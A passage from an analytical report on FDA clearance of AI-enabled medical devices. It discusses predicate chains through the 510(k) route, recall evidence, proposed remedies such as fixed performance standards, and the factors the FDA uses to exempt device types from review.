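The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024, according to Almarie and colleagues, and cleared 159 of them through the 510(k) route. For 155 of these, the public summary identified a primary predicate. Of the 141 different predicates, 91 (64.5%) used machine learning themselves and 50 did not. A few predicates were cited by more than one device, but about a third of the new AI devices cited a product without AI. Almarie and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar pattern for 2019 to 2021.

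Moving from conventional software to a trained network is a large technical change to make in one comparison, more a jump than a creep. The FDA can accept it because, as with the stroke program, the questions about missed cases and false alarms stay the same. Some of these jumps are smaller than they look, since a CT scanner that gains one AI feature is still mostly the same scanner. Almarie and colleagues counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they may have missed a few.

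Creep is more likely in future clearances, as AI devices serve as predicates for other AI devices. The FDA had cleared 137 of the 141 predicates by comparison with an earlier device, and the other four came from De Novo grants. Predicates with machine learning were also newer than the others, with a median age of 1.9 years against 2.8. More than 80% of the new devices relied on a single predicate, so their lineages look more like the single line in the worked example than the tangled ancestry of the hip implant.

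Only 14 of the predicates supported more than one device in 2024. Almarie and colleagues take this as a sign that most predicates serve a single successor and then drop out of use. One year of clearances is too little to show that, because a predicate that supported only one device in 2024 may have supported others in 2022 or 2023.

None of these figures shows that AI devices have become less accurate along a chain, and an outsider would find it hard to check. Only 29.2% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a device correctly leaves unmarked). The real gap is smaller, because the two measures do not suit some products, such as software that sharpens images. Published sensitivities are also not comparable if the companies tested on different patients. A program that catches 90% of obvious strokes may be worse than one that catches 85%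 of subtle ones. If test cases gradually became easier, the published figures could hold steady while the programs got worse.

### Does each submission's own evidence prevent creep?

Defenders of the 510(k) route, such as Shapiro, can reasonably reply that each submission brings its own test data, so the FDA does not rely only on the chain of predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, who are more critical, accept that laboratory testing controls small-scale creep effectively in most cases. Where the FDA has written special controls for a device type, every device of that type has to meet them, whatever its predicate.

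The value of a device's own data depends first on whether the tests cover the ways it might fail. In its 1999 guidance on surgical mesh submissions, the FDA asked manufacturers about the force needed to tear or burst the material, but not about fatigue under repeated loading, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. The paper adds that researchers then knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor. A manufacturer could therefore submit good data of its own for every new mesh without learning how the mesh would behave in a patient over several years.

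New data prevent this kind of decline only if somebody compares them with a fixed standard. In the worked example, large, careful studies of all five successors could have measured 88%, 86% and so on quite accurately, and each device would still have passed, because the reviewers compared it with a predicate that had also declined.

Public records suggest that the data are often thin, but they cannot settle the matter because some evidence may be in the FDA's confidential files. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a study of the ancestry of surgical robots in which 7.3% of clearances provided clinical data and 27.9% provided no supporting data. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which 17.5% had any published research. It also reports that evidence of equivalence for meshes was not publicly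 available, despite a legal requirement.

AI devices mainly lack evidence about their effects on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices to registered trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They argue that the 510(k) route passes such gaps from one generation of devices to the next. Their method probably missed some trials, since it relied on links in FDA summaries and on automated searches. Most AI devices are also diagnostic aids, for which accuracy is a natural first measure. Still, if nobody measured how the first device in a chain affected patients, reviewers cannot tell whether later devices affect them differently.

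Special controls guard against predicate creep better than data alone, but how well depends on what they require. Under its 2020 controls for mammogram software, the FDA judges each new product against the performance of radiologists, so a long line of slightly worse programs would eventually fail. A control that requires a performance test without saying what result is good enough would not have this effect. A minimum standard limits the total loss in performance but still allows losses above the minimum. For example, if the FDA set a minimum sensitivity of 80% for the devices in the table, all five would pass.

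A family of machines that deliver nitric oxide gas to patients shows how much variety special controls can allow. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) scored the similarity in wording of device descriptions and approved uses from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). All the machines descend from one that the FDA classified through De Novo, with special controls. One early machine had 11 direct successors, whose similarity to it ranged from 0.08 to 0.83. Along one line of four comparisons, the scores were 0.32, 0.47, 0.97 and 0.96, so most of the change in wording came in the first two steps. Wording is only a rough guide to engineering, and a company can rewrite its description without changing the machine. But if engineering changes are as uneven, a reviewer might learn more by looking for the few large steps in a chain than by counting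 all the steps.

The reply therefore works for devices whose important failures show up in standard tests with fixed pass marks. It is much weaker for the AI products whose controls set no pass mark, because the FDA relies on reviewers to remember how good the earlier devices were.

### Three remedies

**A fixed standard.** The most direct remedy is to measure every device against a fixed standard, rather than only against its predecessor. If every successor in the table had to come within 2 points of the original, the second, at 86%, would fail. The FDA took a step towards this in November 2018, when it announced a route in which companies would show that their devices meet performance criteria set or recognised by the agency. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, and Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, hoped this route would "eventually supplant" comparisons with specific and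 sometimes old devices, as MobiHealthNews' *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway* reported.

A fixed standard also has drawbacks. It is hard to set for a type of device that is still changing, and it becomes outdated. If the original device caught 90% of cases and current products catch 95%, a new one that catches 89% would still be close enough to pass, even though better products are readily available to patients. For AI, the obvious fixed standard is a shared set of test images that companies never see, but patients and scanners change, and companies that submit many versions can gradually fit their products to even a hidden test. A regulator could reduce these problems by updating the standard publicly and asking for two comparisons, one with the standard and one with a good current product.

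**Retiring old predicates.** In the same announcement, the FDA proposed to publish information about devices cleared based on older predicates and asked for comments on whether ten years was the right starting point (Gottlieb, *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D*). This immediate plan was milder than the ban on older predicates that people sometimes describe. Nearly 20% of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, according to the American Hospital Association (2018).

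An age limit on predicates would do little about creep. No predicate in the worked example is older than 2.2 years. Only one of the ASR XL's seven predicates was clearly more than ten years old, a set of heads and sleeves that the FDA had cleared in January 1997, and the main comparison was with a system less than three years old. A strict limit could make creep worse, because it would stop a manufacturer from comparing a new device with the well-studied original and force it to use a later device in the chain.

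The FDA dropped the focus on a predicate's age after reading the comments. Its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, while recent software may have better protection against cyberattacks. Both points seem right and suggest that the best age for a predicate depends on the type of device.

The 2023 draft recommends that a manufacturer prefer a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods, that has continued to perform as expected, that has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and that has had no design-related recall. If no such predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new device avoids the faults of the predicate it uses. The public summary should describe how the manufacturer chose the predicate.

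This advice is aimed at inherited defects, which the recall evidence in the next section shows are a real concern. It might well have steered mesh manufacturers away from ProteGen once the complications were known. In July 2008 it would not have flagged the ASR for a recall, because DePuy's first withdrawal came a year later. It would also miss the decline in the table, where every predicate has a clean record but performs slightly worse than the one before. The four practices cover the predicate, not the total change since the original.

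Lefkovich and Rothenberg offer an easy way to examine that distance, which is to flag any chain in which the product code changes. This would flag the da Vinci robot, whose ancestors span 15 codes, but miss a stroke program that lost sensitivity through repeated retraining, since its code would stay the same. For AI, the FDA would learn more by requiring each summary to report the new device's performance next to that of the earliest comparable device in its line, on the same test cases where possible.

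Even the existing draft has made little progress. The FDA left it off both lists of guidance that its device centre planned to issue in fiscal year 2026, and MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*, a 2026 trade guide, still describes it as a draft. The guide nevertheless advises manufacturers that reviewers already use the draft's four practices when they examine a choice of predicate. The draft is not binding and would leave the legal test for equivalence unchanged.

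## What recalls show about clearance by comparison

Manufacturers recall devices with recalled predicates far more often than other devices. This is what we would expect if comparison passes faults from one device to the next, but the cause is harder to establish.

### Recalled predicates

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a class I recall, the most serious grade, between 2017 and 2021. It traced each device back to its predicates and forward to the later devices that cited it. Predicates could be identified for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44.1%) had relied on a predicate that also had a class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for another 265 devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one later device with a class I recall.

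These percentages show little on their own, because the researchers chose devices that had already failed. Some types of device may simply have many recalls and many related devices, so the researchers also compared the descendants of recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

Class I recalls are rare, so even a sixfold increase leaves most descendants unaffected. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.8% of the devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 had a class I recall by the end of 2019. If the controls had about that risk, the descendants' risk would be about 5%, or one device in 20. The FDA made a cruder version of this argument in a reply reported in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper,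 2023), comparing fewer than 150 recalls over five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route. But that total includes devices that manufacturers stopped selling long ago or never sold. The comparison also doesn't show whether the FDA could have prevented some of those recalls by asking more about the predicate.

Eric Henry, a compliance adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised two other objections in an interview with Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*. Many recalls are corrections that make a product safe again, and a manufacturer might not recall a predicate until after the FDA has cleared the new device, when it is too late to consider the recall. Henry accepted that class I recalls remain a concern despite the first objection.

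A second study partly answers the objection about timing, because it looked at predicates whose recalls were still ongoing. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used a program to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall. Only about 280 of the 35,176 devices (0.8%) had cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, and their probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices whose predicates had none. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points, so the true increase could be fairly modest or could more than double the average risk.

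The most worrying explanation is an inherited defect. If a faulty alarm circuit carries over from one infusion pump to the next, regulators have cleared a device with a known fault by comparing it to its predecessor. But the two devices might instead belong to a hazardous type, in which almost any fault is serious, and matching can only partly correct for that. A manufacturer that finds a defect may also check its other products for it. In *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, a study for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel notes that repeated recalls can come from extending one recall to more products with the same potential defect. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether each predicate and its descendant had the same fault.

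The cause matters less if the FDA only wants to know which submissions to examine closely. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, trained a model on more than 31,000 submissions, using only information available when the manufacturer applied. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the model rated the first as riskier about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of recalls among the predicates, particularly recent ones, was a strong predictor.

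The researchers then simulated a policy in which the model clears or rejects the easy cases and FDA staff examine the rest. The policy cut the initial 10.3% recall rate by 33% and the FDA's workload by 40.5%. Some caution is warranted, because any policy that rejects more devices will tend to reduce recalls, and the recall rate does not count the patients whom a rejected device would have helped. Still, a recalled predicate seems a good reason to examine a submission more closely. A ban on recalled predicates needs stronger evidence, because it would prevent recalls only if the fault passes from the predicate to the new device.

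### More predicates, more recalls

The FDA's analysis of devices with many predicates, which the Institute of Medicine cited in 2011, proved weak when the agency's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) re-examined the data. The analysis covered 18,332 submissions from 2005 to 2009. Devices with one predicate averaged 1.75 adverse-event reports, those with two to five averaged 1.78, and those with more than five averaged 5.35. CDRH's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates* attributes the 5.35 average at least partly to three devices with unusually many reports. CDRH's computer systems also could not reliably count the predicates in a submission, and most reports lacked the information needed to match them to a cleared device.

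CDRH concluded that a large number of predicates does not, by itself, seem to make a device more likely to perform badly. The data don't support that conclusion. If staff cannot tell which device most reports concern, they can neither confirm nor rule out a link between the number of predicates and poor performance.

Everhart and colleagues avoided the problem of the three devices by asking only whether each device had a recall, so no device could count more than once. Devices had 2.6 predicates on average, and an increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a small increase in the probability of recall, 1.25 percentage points.

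The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, a summary of the research, suggests that unusual combinations of devices can affect safety in unexpected ways. The ASR hip, whose three features were matched to different predicates, would fit that explanation. Maisel, who had earlier found more recalls among devices with six to ten predicates, offers a more mundane one. Many of these submissions cover several products, such as a set of diagnostic tests, and a submission with ten products has ten chances of a recall. Maisel could not adjust for this with the available data. Which explanation is right matters less for AI devices, since most rely on a single predicate.

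### Older predicates, fewer recalls

Everhart and colleagues also found fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older. The newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average, and an increase of one standard deviation in its age was associated with a recall probability 0.78 percentage points lower, or about 10.6% instead of 11.4% for the average device. In earlier data, Maisel had also found that both the newest and the oldest predicates tended to be younger among recalled devices.

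One interpretation, from the University of Minnesota summary, is that newer predicates may have problems nobody has found yet. The timing of recalls supports this. In the data Maisel analysed, the yearly recall rate was 1.6% to 1.9% in the first three years after clearance and 0.9% to 1.1% in years five and six. A manufacturer can check whether a five-year-old predicate was recalled during those riskier first three years, but a one-year-old predicate is still in them. The median predicate age for AI devices cleared in 2024 was 2.2 years, so more than half of them relied on a predicate that was still in that period.

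This evidence counts somewhat against the FDA's 2018 plan to discourage the use of old predicates. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?*, the agency worried that old predicates might not reflect the newest technology and performance standards. Recalls can't really show whether that concern is justified, though, because there is no reason to recall an outdated device that works as labeled.

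Even so, a predicate's age is a poor measure of maturity. The association is small, and part of it may come from differences between fields. Slow-moving fields would tend to have older predicates and may have fewer recalls because their products are simpler. Dubin and colleagues found recalls for 2.6% of physical medicine devices and 16.1% of radiology devices.

A more basic difficulty is that a new technique can be cleared by comparison with an old predicate. For example, some AI devices cite predicates without AI, which tend to be older than those with AI. If regulators judged a technique's maturity by the age of the predicate, a company's first switch from conventional software to a neural network could look more mature than the tenth revision of a well-known network.

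### Comparison against direct evidence

Nearly all devices come through the 510(k) route, so it would account for most recalls even if its devices were individually much safer than others. Critics of the route often point out that it does account for most recalls, and one earlier study put its share of high-risk recalls at 71%. Dubin and colleagues instead followed every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or originally approved through PMA between 2008 and 2017, and recorded recalls until the end of 2019.

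| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Had any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Had a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

At any given time after reaching the market, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first class I recall. The researchers had expected 510(k) devices to have the higher risk of recall.

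This does not show that comparison is a better test than direct evidence. PMA devices are the riskiest by definition, and manufacturers and the FDA watch them more closely after approval, so they are more likely to find faults. Records also differ between the two routes. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance with its own number, while a change to a PMA device usually becomes a supplement to the original approval, and the FDA lists any recall under the original number. This happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, a heart device recalled because of a change introduced by a supplement. Earlier studies that Dubin and colleagues cite found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so one PMA entry can cover dozens of versions.

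These supplements can produce something similar to predicate creep on the route that requires direct evidence. The original device may have had a good clinical trial, but patients eventually receive a modified version. According to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of a class I recall.

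Better premarket evidence may also predict later recalls less well than one would hope. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes Maryam Mooghali and colleagues' analysis of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices, their premarket studies and their regulatory history were not significantly associated with recalls. With only 193 devices, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. All the devices had gone through PMA, so the result does not mean that dropping the premarket trials would be harmless.

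### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

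Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

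The 43.4% figure probably makes early failure look more common than it is. Most AI devices are recent, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot yet have been recalled in its fourth year. A few devices can also account for a large share of recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 113 recalls of 40 devices in a slightly smaller group of 691. One device had 27 of those recalls, and four devices together had nearly half.

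In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted devices rather than events and found recalls for 43 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Lee and colleagues found 60 only three months later, which suggests that the two teams matched the records differently.

| Type of device | Devices | Had a recall |
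|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The threefold difference between devices with and without a clinical study largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without. The 95% credible intervals were about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%. Under their model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

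Ren and colleagues nevertheless highlight devices with missing study information. At any given time, the risk of a recall was 1.39 times as high for these devices, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is also consistent with no effect or even a slightly lower risk. The researchers counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave that at least an 80% probability, a looser standard than most medical research uses. Several of their other associations also have intervals consistent with no effect. However, their method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, so it may understate a real one.

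The clearest result is that hardware was associated with 4.45 times the risk of recall (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 is harder to interpret. A CT scanner with one AI feature has many parts that can fail, and its manufacturer may see little need for a clinical study of the whole machine. If so, some of the apparent effect of missing validation would be due to hardware.

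The label "clinical study" also covers evidence of very different quality. Windecker, Baj and colleagues, who assembled the data that Ren's team used, found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) that only 12 of the 505 devices with a reported study had a randomised one. For 259 of the 505, the public summary did not describe the study's design. A good trial might prevent far more recalls than these averages suggest, but there are too few good trials to tell.

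Many recalls of AI devices have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list reasons including short battery life, a broken tilt mechanism, noise that could damage a patient's hearing, and grease that left marks on head scans. Software caused most of the recalls, but often through ordinary programming faults, such as flipped images or scans from the wrong patient. Only one of their examples for the 40 devices clearly describes software that was not sensitive enough at its main task.

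The FDA's categories for recall causes do not separate these problems. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls of AI devices by their recorded cause. "Software design" accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. None of the FDA's 42 categories is for unsuitable training data or a network that performs badly on new patients. A company would probably record either problem under software or device design, as it would an ordinary bug.

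### How the risk falls with time

Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of AI devices remain free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. These estimates account for recent devices having had less time to be recalled.

The risk in the first year is therefore 100% − 96.6% = 3.4%. If the share of devices without a recall falls from *S*₁ to *S*₂ over *n* later years, the average yearly risk is 1 − (*S*₂/*S*₁)^(1/*n*). The formula divides by *S*₁ because only devices without a recall can still have their first. For years two and three, 93.5/96.6 is about 0.968, and its square root is about 0.984, which gives a risk of 1.6% a year.

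| Period after clearance | Recall-free at start | Recall-free at end | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The yearly risk of recall falls by almost three quarters. For comparison, Maisel reports that 98.4% of all 510(k) devices cleared between 2003 and 2009 were free of recalls after one year, and 92.6% after five. AI devices therefore had about twice the risk in their first year, but a slightly lower yearly risk over the next four (about 1.3% against 1.5%). The technique itself may not explain the first-year difference, since the two groups come from different periods and AI is concentrated in radiology, where recalls are common.

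The risk of recall would fall over time even if no device ever improved, because faulty devices would be recalled and drop out. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that a technique is maturing, although manufacturers do fix faults as they find them. Suppose 6% of devices have a serious fault, and each year manufacturers recall half of the faulty devices that remain. The other 94% have a constant risk of 0.5% a year. The overall risk would then be about 3.5% in the first year, 1.7% a year in years two and three, and 0.8% a year in years four and five, which is very close to the real pattern.

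Under that explanation, five years without a recall is evidence that a particular device is safe, but it is very little evidence about the next device built with the same technique. The next device has the same 6% chance of a serious fault, and its first-year risk is again 3.5%. To find out whether a technique has become safer, researchers would have to compare the first-year risk of devices cleared in different years, such as 2018, 2021 and 2024.

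The estimates for the later years have other weaknesses. They come only from devices cleared before about 2020, which may differ from current ones. Hospitals may also have replaced older programs with newer versions, leaving fewer people to notice faults in the older ones. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The high risk in the first year gives some support for an early check, but the lower risk later is weaker support for ending scrutiny.

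### What recalls leave out

A recall rate counts devices rather than patients, so it doesn't measure harm per use. A program that one hospital uses and a program that examines a million scans a year each count as one device. The second will usually have more reported faults because more people use it, even if it makes fewer mistakes per scan.

A recall's grade is also an unreliable guide to total harm. The ASR hip recall was only class II, but Dubin and colleagues judge that it had a much larger effect on public health than the class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year. Conversely, Maisel points out that a company may recall a device when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%.

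A recall requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to the device and decide that it needs correcting, so some serious problems never lead to one. Bayer withdrew Essure, an implant for permanent sterilisation, without a formal recall, even though the FDA had published several updates and guidance documents about it. Companies can also correct software through routine updates not labelled as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

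This is a particular problem for diagnostic AI. Staff will notice a scanner that won't start, but a missed cancer looks like a normal result. This difference may partly explain the 2.1% recall rate for standalone software and the scarcity of recalls for poor detection. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that hardly any AI devices have studies of patient outcomes, so there is little independent evidence that could reveal harm the recall system missed. The older mammogram software also had few recalls, even though it had no measurable benefit.

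A low recall rate can therefore mean that a device is safe or that nobody is checking, and closer monitoring can raise the rate without any device getting worse. A regulator that rewarded low recall rates with lighter review would give manufacturers a reason to search less carefully for faults.

None of these studies randomly assigned devices to different predicates, evidence requirements or routes. Manufacturers choose their predicates, and a device's risk largely determines its route. The association between a device's recall and its predicate's recall is large enough that some of it probably reflects inherited faults. The associations with a predicate's age and the number of predicates are small enough that differences between types of device could explain them entirely.

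Some of the strongest associations may also be partly circular. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 8 of the 16 devices that appeared both in the FDA's database of incident reports and in European collections of safety notices. Manufacturers issue those notices to announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall can be two records of the same event.

A recall applies to a product, so it may not reflect the safety of the AI technique the product uses. If the locking mechanism fails on a scanner that uses a neural network, the recall counts against an AI device even though the network didn't cause the fault. Recalls can also miss a problem with the technique itself. If networks from several companies all performed badly on images from a new scanner, the FDA's records might show a handful of seemingly unrelated software faults, or nothing at all if each company fixed the problem in a routine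 update.

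## When the FDA treats a technique as well established

The FDA makes decisions about types of device and has no procedure for declaring that a technique, such as a neural network for reading scans, has become safe enough. It comes closest to judging a technique when it considers exempting a class II device type from 510(k) review, because it then has to assess how well people understand what makes such a device work. The agency has used the same four factors to decide on exemptions since 1998, and AI imaging software does poorly on most of them.

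### The four factors

The FDA restated the factors in December 2025, when it opened Harrison.ai's petition to public comment. It generally considers whether:

1. the device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks that come from its inherent characteristics;
2. the characteristics that the device needs for safe and effective performance are well established;
3. users will readily detect changes that could affect safety and effectiveness, by looking at the device or by routine testing, before the changes cause harm, or else the changes will not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment;
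4. changes to the device are unlikely to put it in a different class.

An elastic bandage has little history of misleading claims or inherent risk. AI devices have a worse record on claims because companies often market them with capabilities the FDA has not reviewed. Detection software also carries an inherent risk, because adjusting a given program to catch more disease usually makes it mark more healthy tissue too.

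The National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank that opposed the petition, criticises the factor itself in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It argues that few devices have good follow-up studies, so for many of them nobody can know whether there is a history of problems, and that an older version's record does not guarantee the next version. The second objection would count against every exemption, including the one for elastic bandages, but it matters much more for products that vary a lot within a type, as AI software does.

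**Established characteristics.** A manufacturer that copies the width, material and stretch of a good bandage will get another good bandage. With cancer-detection software, two companies could use the same network design and number of training scans, and one program could still miss far more cancers because it was trained on easier cases. Developers and regulators know a good deal about how to test such software, but they can't yet predict its accuracy from its specifications.

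Some relevant characteristics are also outside the program. The National Center for Health Research points out that accuracy can change when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, even if the code stays the same.

**Changes that users would notice.** Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, and 50 of them have a cancer that the software could find. The software catches 90% of these cancers, so it misses an average of five a year. An update then lowers the detection rate to 85%, which raises the average to 7.5. The yearly number varies by about two through chance alone, so the clinic could easily mistake the extra misses for a bad year. It would also learn of them only when the cancers were later diagnosed.

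False alarms are easier to notice than missed cancers. If the update marked images from 10% of healthy women instead of 5%, radiologists would see about 1,000 such women a year instead of 500 and would probably complain within weeks. So users can detect some harmful changes, but not an increase in missed cancers, which matters most in screening. The factor allows an exemption for undetectable changes if they add no material risk, but an extra missed cancer is a material risk.

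The FDA defines image-detection software as a tool that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, and specifies that it does not replace the radiologist, sort patients by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. A commenter on the 2018 proposal asked about software that measures disease risk and software that reorders a radiologist's worklist. The agency replied that these were probably a diagnostic device and a triage device, which have their own regulations. Both are still class II, but a company could turn detection software into either one with an update, whereas a bandage manufacturer can't change what its product does so easily. An update could also let the software work without a radiologist, which might well call for a higher class.

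An FDA exemption from the 510(k) requirement has limits. The FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) explains that an exemption covers only devices with "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of those already sold within the type. A manufacturer whose product goes beyond these still has to file a 510(k). The agency can also exempt only part of a type. In 2020, it exempted certain optical systems that record position and movement, but only those for prescription use.

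In principle, the limit on characteristics would catch a new technique. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its product still fits the familiar type, and what counts as familiar changes as new products reach the market. In September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), DeepHealth announced clearance of a chest X-ray detection tool built on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. If such tools were exempt, the next company could argue that foundation models are now an existing characteristic of the type, even if its own model was quite different.

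### What twenty years of mammogram software established

Reclassification has its own legal test, so the FDA did not have to apply the four factors when it moved image-detection software from class III to class II in January 2020. In the same order, it considered exempting the software from 510(k) review but decided that review was still necessary.

The order describes the type by what the software does, and its only reference to technique is that the software uses "pattern recognition and data analysis". Both a program from 1998 and a deep neural network fit that description. Older systems typically used fixed statistical rules to combine image features that engineers had chosen, such as the shape of a bright spot, whereas a deep network learns its own features from examples. The FDA was therefore using experience with one technique to set the level of review for another.

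Some of that experience did carry over. The hazards are the same, since either kind of program can miss a cancer or mark a healthy spot. The testing methods also transfer, because the FDA's requirements make sense whichever method the software uses to mark images. A manufacturer has to describe the algorithm, including its limitations, and show that radiologists read images better with the software. Its test must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate accuracy within each group. The label has to describe situations in which the software may fail.

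The older software's record of trouble-free use was much less relevant, because it relied on hand-designed features and a network makes different mistakes for different reasons. The FDA could accept such weak evidence because every new product would still be tested individually.

The record also contained less evidence than the number of years suggests. The commenter who wanted manufacturers to collect data after release had also asked that clinicians be retrained periodically and that there be a process for checking that the software still performed as expected. The FDA answered that it had never required postmarket studies of this software and had seen no signals that they were necessary. This reasoning is nearly circular, because such studies would have been one of the main ways to produce a signal. The one recall mentioned in the order was for selling a device without the required approval,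 so it doesn't show whether the software was accurate.

Better evidence was available, but the final order does not mention the 2015 study in which Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from the older mammogram software. The National Center for Health Research also cites a 2007 study of the same kind of software, and says the lesson was that more women were called back for further tests and there were more false positives, without a clear reduction in deaths.

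The reclassification may still have been right. The older software had gone through the FDA's most extensive review and still brought no measurable benefit in practice, so it wasn't clear that keeping that level of review protected anyone. Requiring evidence that radiologists improve with the software at least targets the right problem. It is less certain to solve it, because radiologists in a study may pay closer attention to the software's marks than they would in a busy clinic. The FDA kept its general power to order surveillance of class II devices after release, but it did not make surveillance a condition for this type.

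### An attempt to exempt 83 types by counting reports

On 15 January 2021, five days before the first Trump administration left office, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, proposed exempting 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the list included AI and computer-aided detection software, such as programs that look for disease on lung CT scans. The list also included a ventilator for home use.

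HHS presented the plan as a way to make permanent some of the flexibility the FDA had allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. As evidence, it cited a count of reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. Some of the device types had no reports. For 50 others, HHS relied on the absence of reports classified as deaths.

The new administration withdrew the proposal in April, and the FDA explained in its notice why the count of reports could not support it. One of the 50 device types had no death reports but had 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions. People who file reports choose the category themselves, so some deaths may have been filed under another one. Many events also go unreported, and a device type can have few reports because few hospitals use it. Nobody can calculate a rate from the number of reports without knowing how often people use the device.

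The most relevant objection for AI is that adverse-event reports are poor evidence of effectiveness. The notice gives the example of devices that measure eye pressure, record heart rhythms or monitor seizures. A wrong reading from one of these can lead a doctor to make the wrong decision about treatment or surgery, and the error may not appear in MAUDE. Errors in diagnostic software can mislead doctors and go unreported in much the same way.

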